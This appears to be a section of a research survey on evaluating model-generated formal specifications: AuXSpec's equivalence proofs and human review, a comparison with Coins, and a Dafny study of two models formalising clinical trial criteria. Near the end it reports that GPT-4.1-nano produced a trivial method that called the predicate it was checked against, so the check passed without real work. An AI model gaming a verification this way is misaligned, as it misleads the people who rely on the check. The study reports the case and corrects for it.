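Model judges had approved all of these specifications. The three kinds of judge for specifications rejected only 1.7% to 3.8% of the components they checked, and every rejected problem passed after repairs. In two problems, a justified rejection led to a repair that introduced the error the reviewer later found. In another, the judge flagged a defect and then accepted it on a second reading.

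The 14 errors amount to 4.7% of the 300 specifications, and the equivalence proofs would have missed nine of them. Nobody has reviewed the other 2,737 problems by hand. If they are like these 300, about 80 of them still contain a specification error that both versions share. That estimate is rough because it rests on nine cases.

### Checking what the trained models wrote

Wang and colleagues applied the same two checks to specifications that models wrote for AuXSpec-Test. For each model and each problem it had solved, they drew one accepted specification at random and tried to prove that its two versions agree. Simple automatic tactics settled some of these theorems. The agents then worked on all the remaining theorems from the two AuXSpec models and at most 40 from each of the other models.

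The estimated mismatch in the table assumes that the theorems nobody attempted have counterexamples as often as those that the agents worked on.

| Model | Accepted specifications | Theorem proved | Counterexample found | Not attempted | Estimated mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuXSpec-27B | 253 | 251 | 2 | 0 | 0.8% |
| AuXSpec-9B | 248 | 246 | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |
| AuXSpec-27B before reinforcement learning | 122 | 73 | 1 | 48 | 1.8% |
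| AuXSpec-9B before reinforcement learning | 73 | 62 | 1 | 10 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86 | 55 | 1 | 30 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179 | 97 | 0 | 82 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 244 | 133 | 0 | 111 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 118 | 87 | 0 | 31 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 251 | 112 | 0 | 139 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 230 | 79 | 0 | 151 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 163 | 90 | 0 | 73 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
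| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Both AuXSpec models have a success rate of 99.2%. The 9B model has two failures, but one involves floating-point arithmetic and has no counterexample, so the model's mismatch rate is 0.4%.

The differences between models are too small to rank them. Each estimate between 1.7% and 2.0% comes from a single counterexample, and most of the estimates of zero come from samples. For Claude Opus 5, the agents found no counterexample in 40 attempts. At the 95% level, that result is still compatible with nine mismatches among the 111 specifications they did not try, or 3.7% of the model's total.

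Two team members then reviewed 100 accepted specifications, 50 from each AuXSpec model. They didn't know which model had written each specification or how it had done on the tests and proofs. Each read 60, and they agreed on all 20 that both read.

They judged 90 of the 100 correct, 43 from the 27B model and 47 from the 9B model. In the other ten, the precondition left out a constraint stated in the problem description. Three omitted a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits, three a range of values or permitted characters, three a structural property of the input, and one the format of a time. All the postconditions were correct.

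The equivalence theorem assumes that the input satisfies the generated precondition. If the precondition admits inputs it should exclude, the theorem covers those too, and it fails only if the two versions disagree on one of them. This happened with a specification the 9B model generated for removing the outermost parentheses from a string. Its precondition admitted strings with unbalanced parentheses, and the two versions disagreed on one of those. In most cases the two versions agree on the extra inputs, so the theorem holds even though the precondition is wrong.

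AuXSpec's other checks hardly cover preconditions either. Each problem has only three tests with invalid inputs, and the judge that compares the postcondition with the description doesn't check the constraints on the input. Before the review, the team had also compared each precondition with the reference on random inputs. That comparison missed the errors because random inputs rarely fall just outside a limit that the precondition omits.

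A missing input constraint is less dangerous than a wrong postcondition. A program proved to meet a specification that lacks only an input constraint is still correct on every valid input, because the proof covers those inputs as well as the extra ones. However, the proof may be harder, or impossible if no sensible output exists for one of the extra inputs.

The reviewers found no wrong postcondition among 100, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on the share that are wrong, by the formula used earlier for Verina's 20 inspections. The reviewers belonged to the team that built AuXSpec, so an independent review would be stronger evidence. The bound applies only to AuXSpec's two models and to problems with a single accepted answer.

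### Why 99.2% and 31.0% answer different questions

In Coins, Yang and colleagues could prove the generated specification equivalent to the human one for only 31.0% of the problems on which both had passed the tests. AuXSpec's 99.2% is much higher, but the two teams proved different theorems, so the gap doesn't mean that AuXSpec's tests are three times as reliable.

AuXSpec compares a specification with a second version deliberately kept close to it. Simple tactics proved about a fifth of the theorems for its two trained models. Coins compares a model's specification with one that a person wrote separately. The two may express the same idea with different definitions, such as a recursive function and a set of rules, and the prover has to show that these are equivalent. The Coins theorem also covers every input, while AuXSpec's covers only inputs that the generated precondition allows.

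The effort also differed. In Coins, the prover had three attempts to write a complete file for each direction of the equivalence. AuXSpec's agents could split a theorem into lemmas and keep working until they had a proof or a counterexample. For problems with separately written versions, they used a median of 13 lemmas per problem to prove the dataset's theorems.

As a result, a failure means something different in each study. Three of AuXSpec's four failures are confirmed disagreements. In Coins, 17 of the 29 pairs remain undecided, and anywhere from none to all of those 17 could be real disagreements.

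The Coins figure would probably be higher with AuXSpec's agents. AuXSpec's own figure would be lower if the agents had to prove the whole specification, including its precondition, equivalent to the reviewed reference. At least ten of the 100 reviewed specifications are missing constraints and would fail such a proof, so the success rate on those 100 could not exceed 90%.

Neither percentage measures how often tests accept a wrong specification. AuXSpec's theorem can hold for a wrong specification, as it did for nine benchmark problems, and a proof in Coins can fail for a correct one. To estimate the error rate, someone must determine which accepted specifications are wrong.

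Human reviewers found low but varied rates of errors that the tests had missed. In nl2postcond's hand-labelled sample, 1.1% of all assertions passed the tests but were wrong, and Verina's 20 inspected cases contained no errors. In AuXSpec, reviewers found errors in 4.7% of the benchmark's original specifications and 10% of the models' accepted ones, even though these had also passed the judges. Much of the variation may come from what the reviewers checked. All ten errors in the models' specifications in AuXSpec were in preconditions, which nl2postcond doesn't evaluate.

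### When the reference misstates the intent

Tests rely on their labels, and equivalence proofs rely on the reference specification. If either contains a mistake, a generated specification with the same mistake passes and a correct one may fail.

Such mistakes are common even in widely used material. While preparing their training data, Wang and colleagues removed stored tests whose inputs broke the constraints in the problem description. These made up 1.1% of 90,885 tests from Codeforces and 9.6% of 22,115 from AtCoder, another contest site. For 361 of 4,314 Codeforces problems, no reference solution reproduced the stored results. References that people write for proofs are not necessarily better, since about half of Clever's specifications contain errors.

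One way to avoid needing a trusted reference is to have two models formalise the same text separately and check whether they agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tried this with the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials. One model, the Specifier, listed the conditions in the text, such as an age limit, and a script turned the list into a Dafny predicate. A second model, the Implementer, read the same text and wrote a method that decides whether a patient qualifies. It saw the names and types of the predicate's variables but not the predicate's limits. Dafny then tried to prove that the method and the predicate give the same answer for every possible patient.

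In an invented example, the text admits "patients from 18 to 65 years of age". The Specifier writes 18 ≤ age ≤ 65, but the Implementer reads the upper limit as excluding anyone who has turned 65. A program written from either reading could pass verification against that reading. The conflict appears only when Dafny compares the two and the proof fails for a patient aged 65.

Maji first gave both models the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 documents on the first attempt, but this shows little because the models had no chance to interpret the text differently. Mutation tests, in which Dafny rejected every altered version of the predicates, didn't reveal the problem because they check whether a predicate is precise, not whether it matches the text.

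Agreement was much lower when each model interpreted the text independently. The percentages exclude documents for which a model produced no usable formalisation.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One model missed a criterion | Contradictory limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
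| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two formalisations agreed on only 54 of 91 documents (59.3%). Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts, which told the Specifier to follow the wording literally and the Implementer to reason about the clinical intent and infer limits that the text only implies. The result shows that two defensible ways of reading a text can lead to different formal conditions, but it doesn't measure how consistently a model formalises a text under the same instructions.

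Newer models didn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with each other less often than GPT-4.1-mini did with itself, and they contradicted each other on 42.7% of the documents. When GPT-4.1-nano was the Implementer, the usual problem was overlooked criteria. On average, it extracted only 44.2% of the variables in the Specifier's predicate, compared with 76.4% when the two models traded roles.

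One of the 13 agreements in that pairing was trivial. GPT-4.1-nano's method called the Specifier's predicate and returned its result, so it was bound to meet its postcondition, and Dafny verified it. Maji found this by inspecting the code and corrected the agreement rate from 14.3% to 13.2%.

The study has no correct answers to compare with, so a disagreement doesn't show which model was wrong. Two models can also agree because they misread a text in the same way, which is more likely if both are copies of one model, so agreement doesn't prove that either was right. A disagreement is still useful because it can be turned into a specific question that the people who designed the trial can answer, such as whether a 65-year-old may take part.
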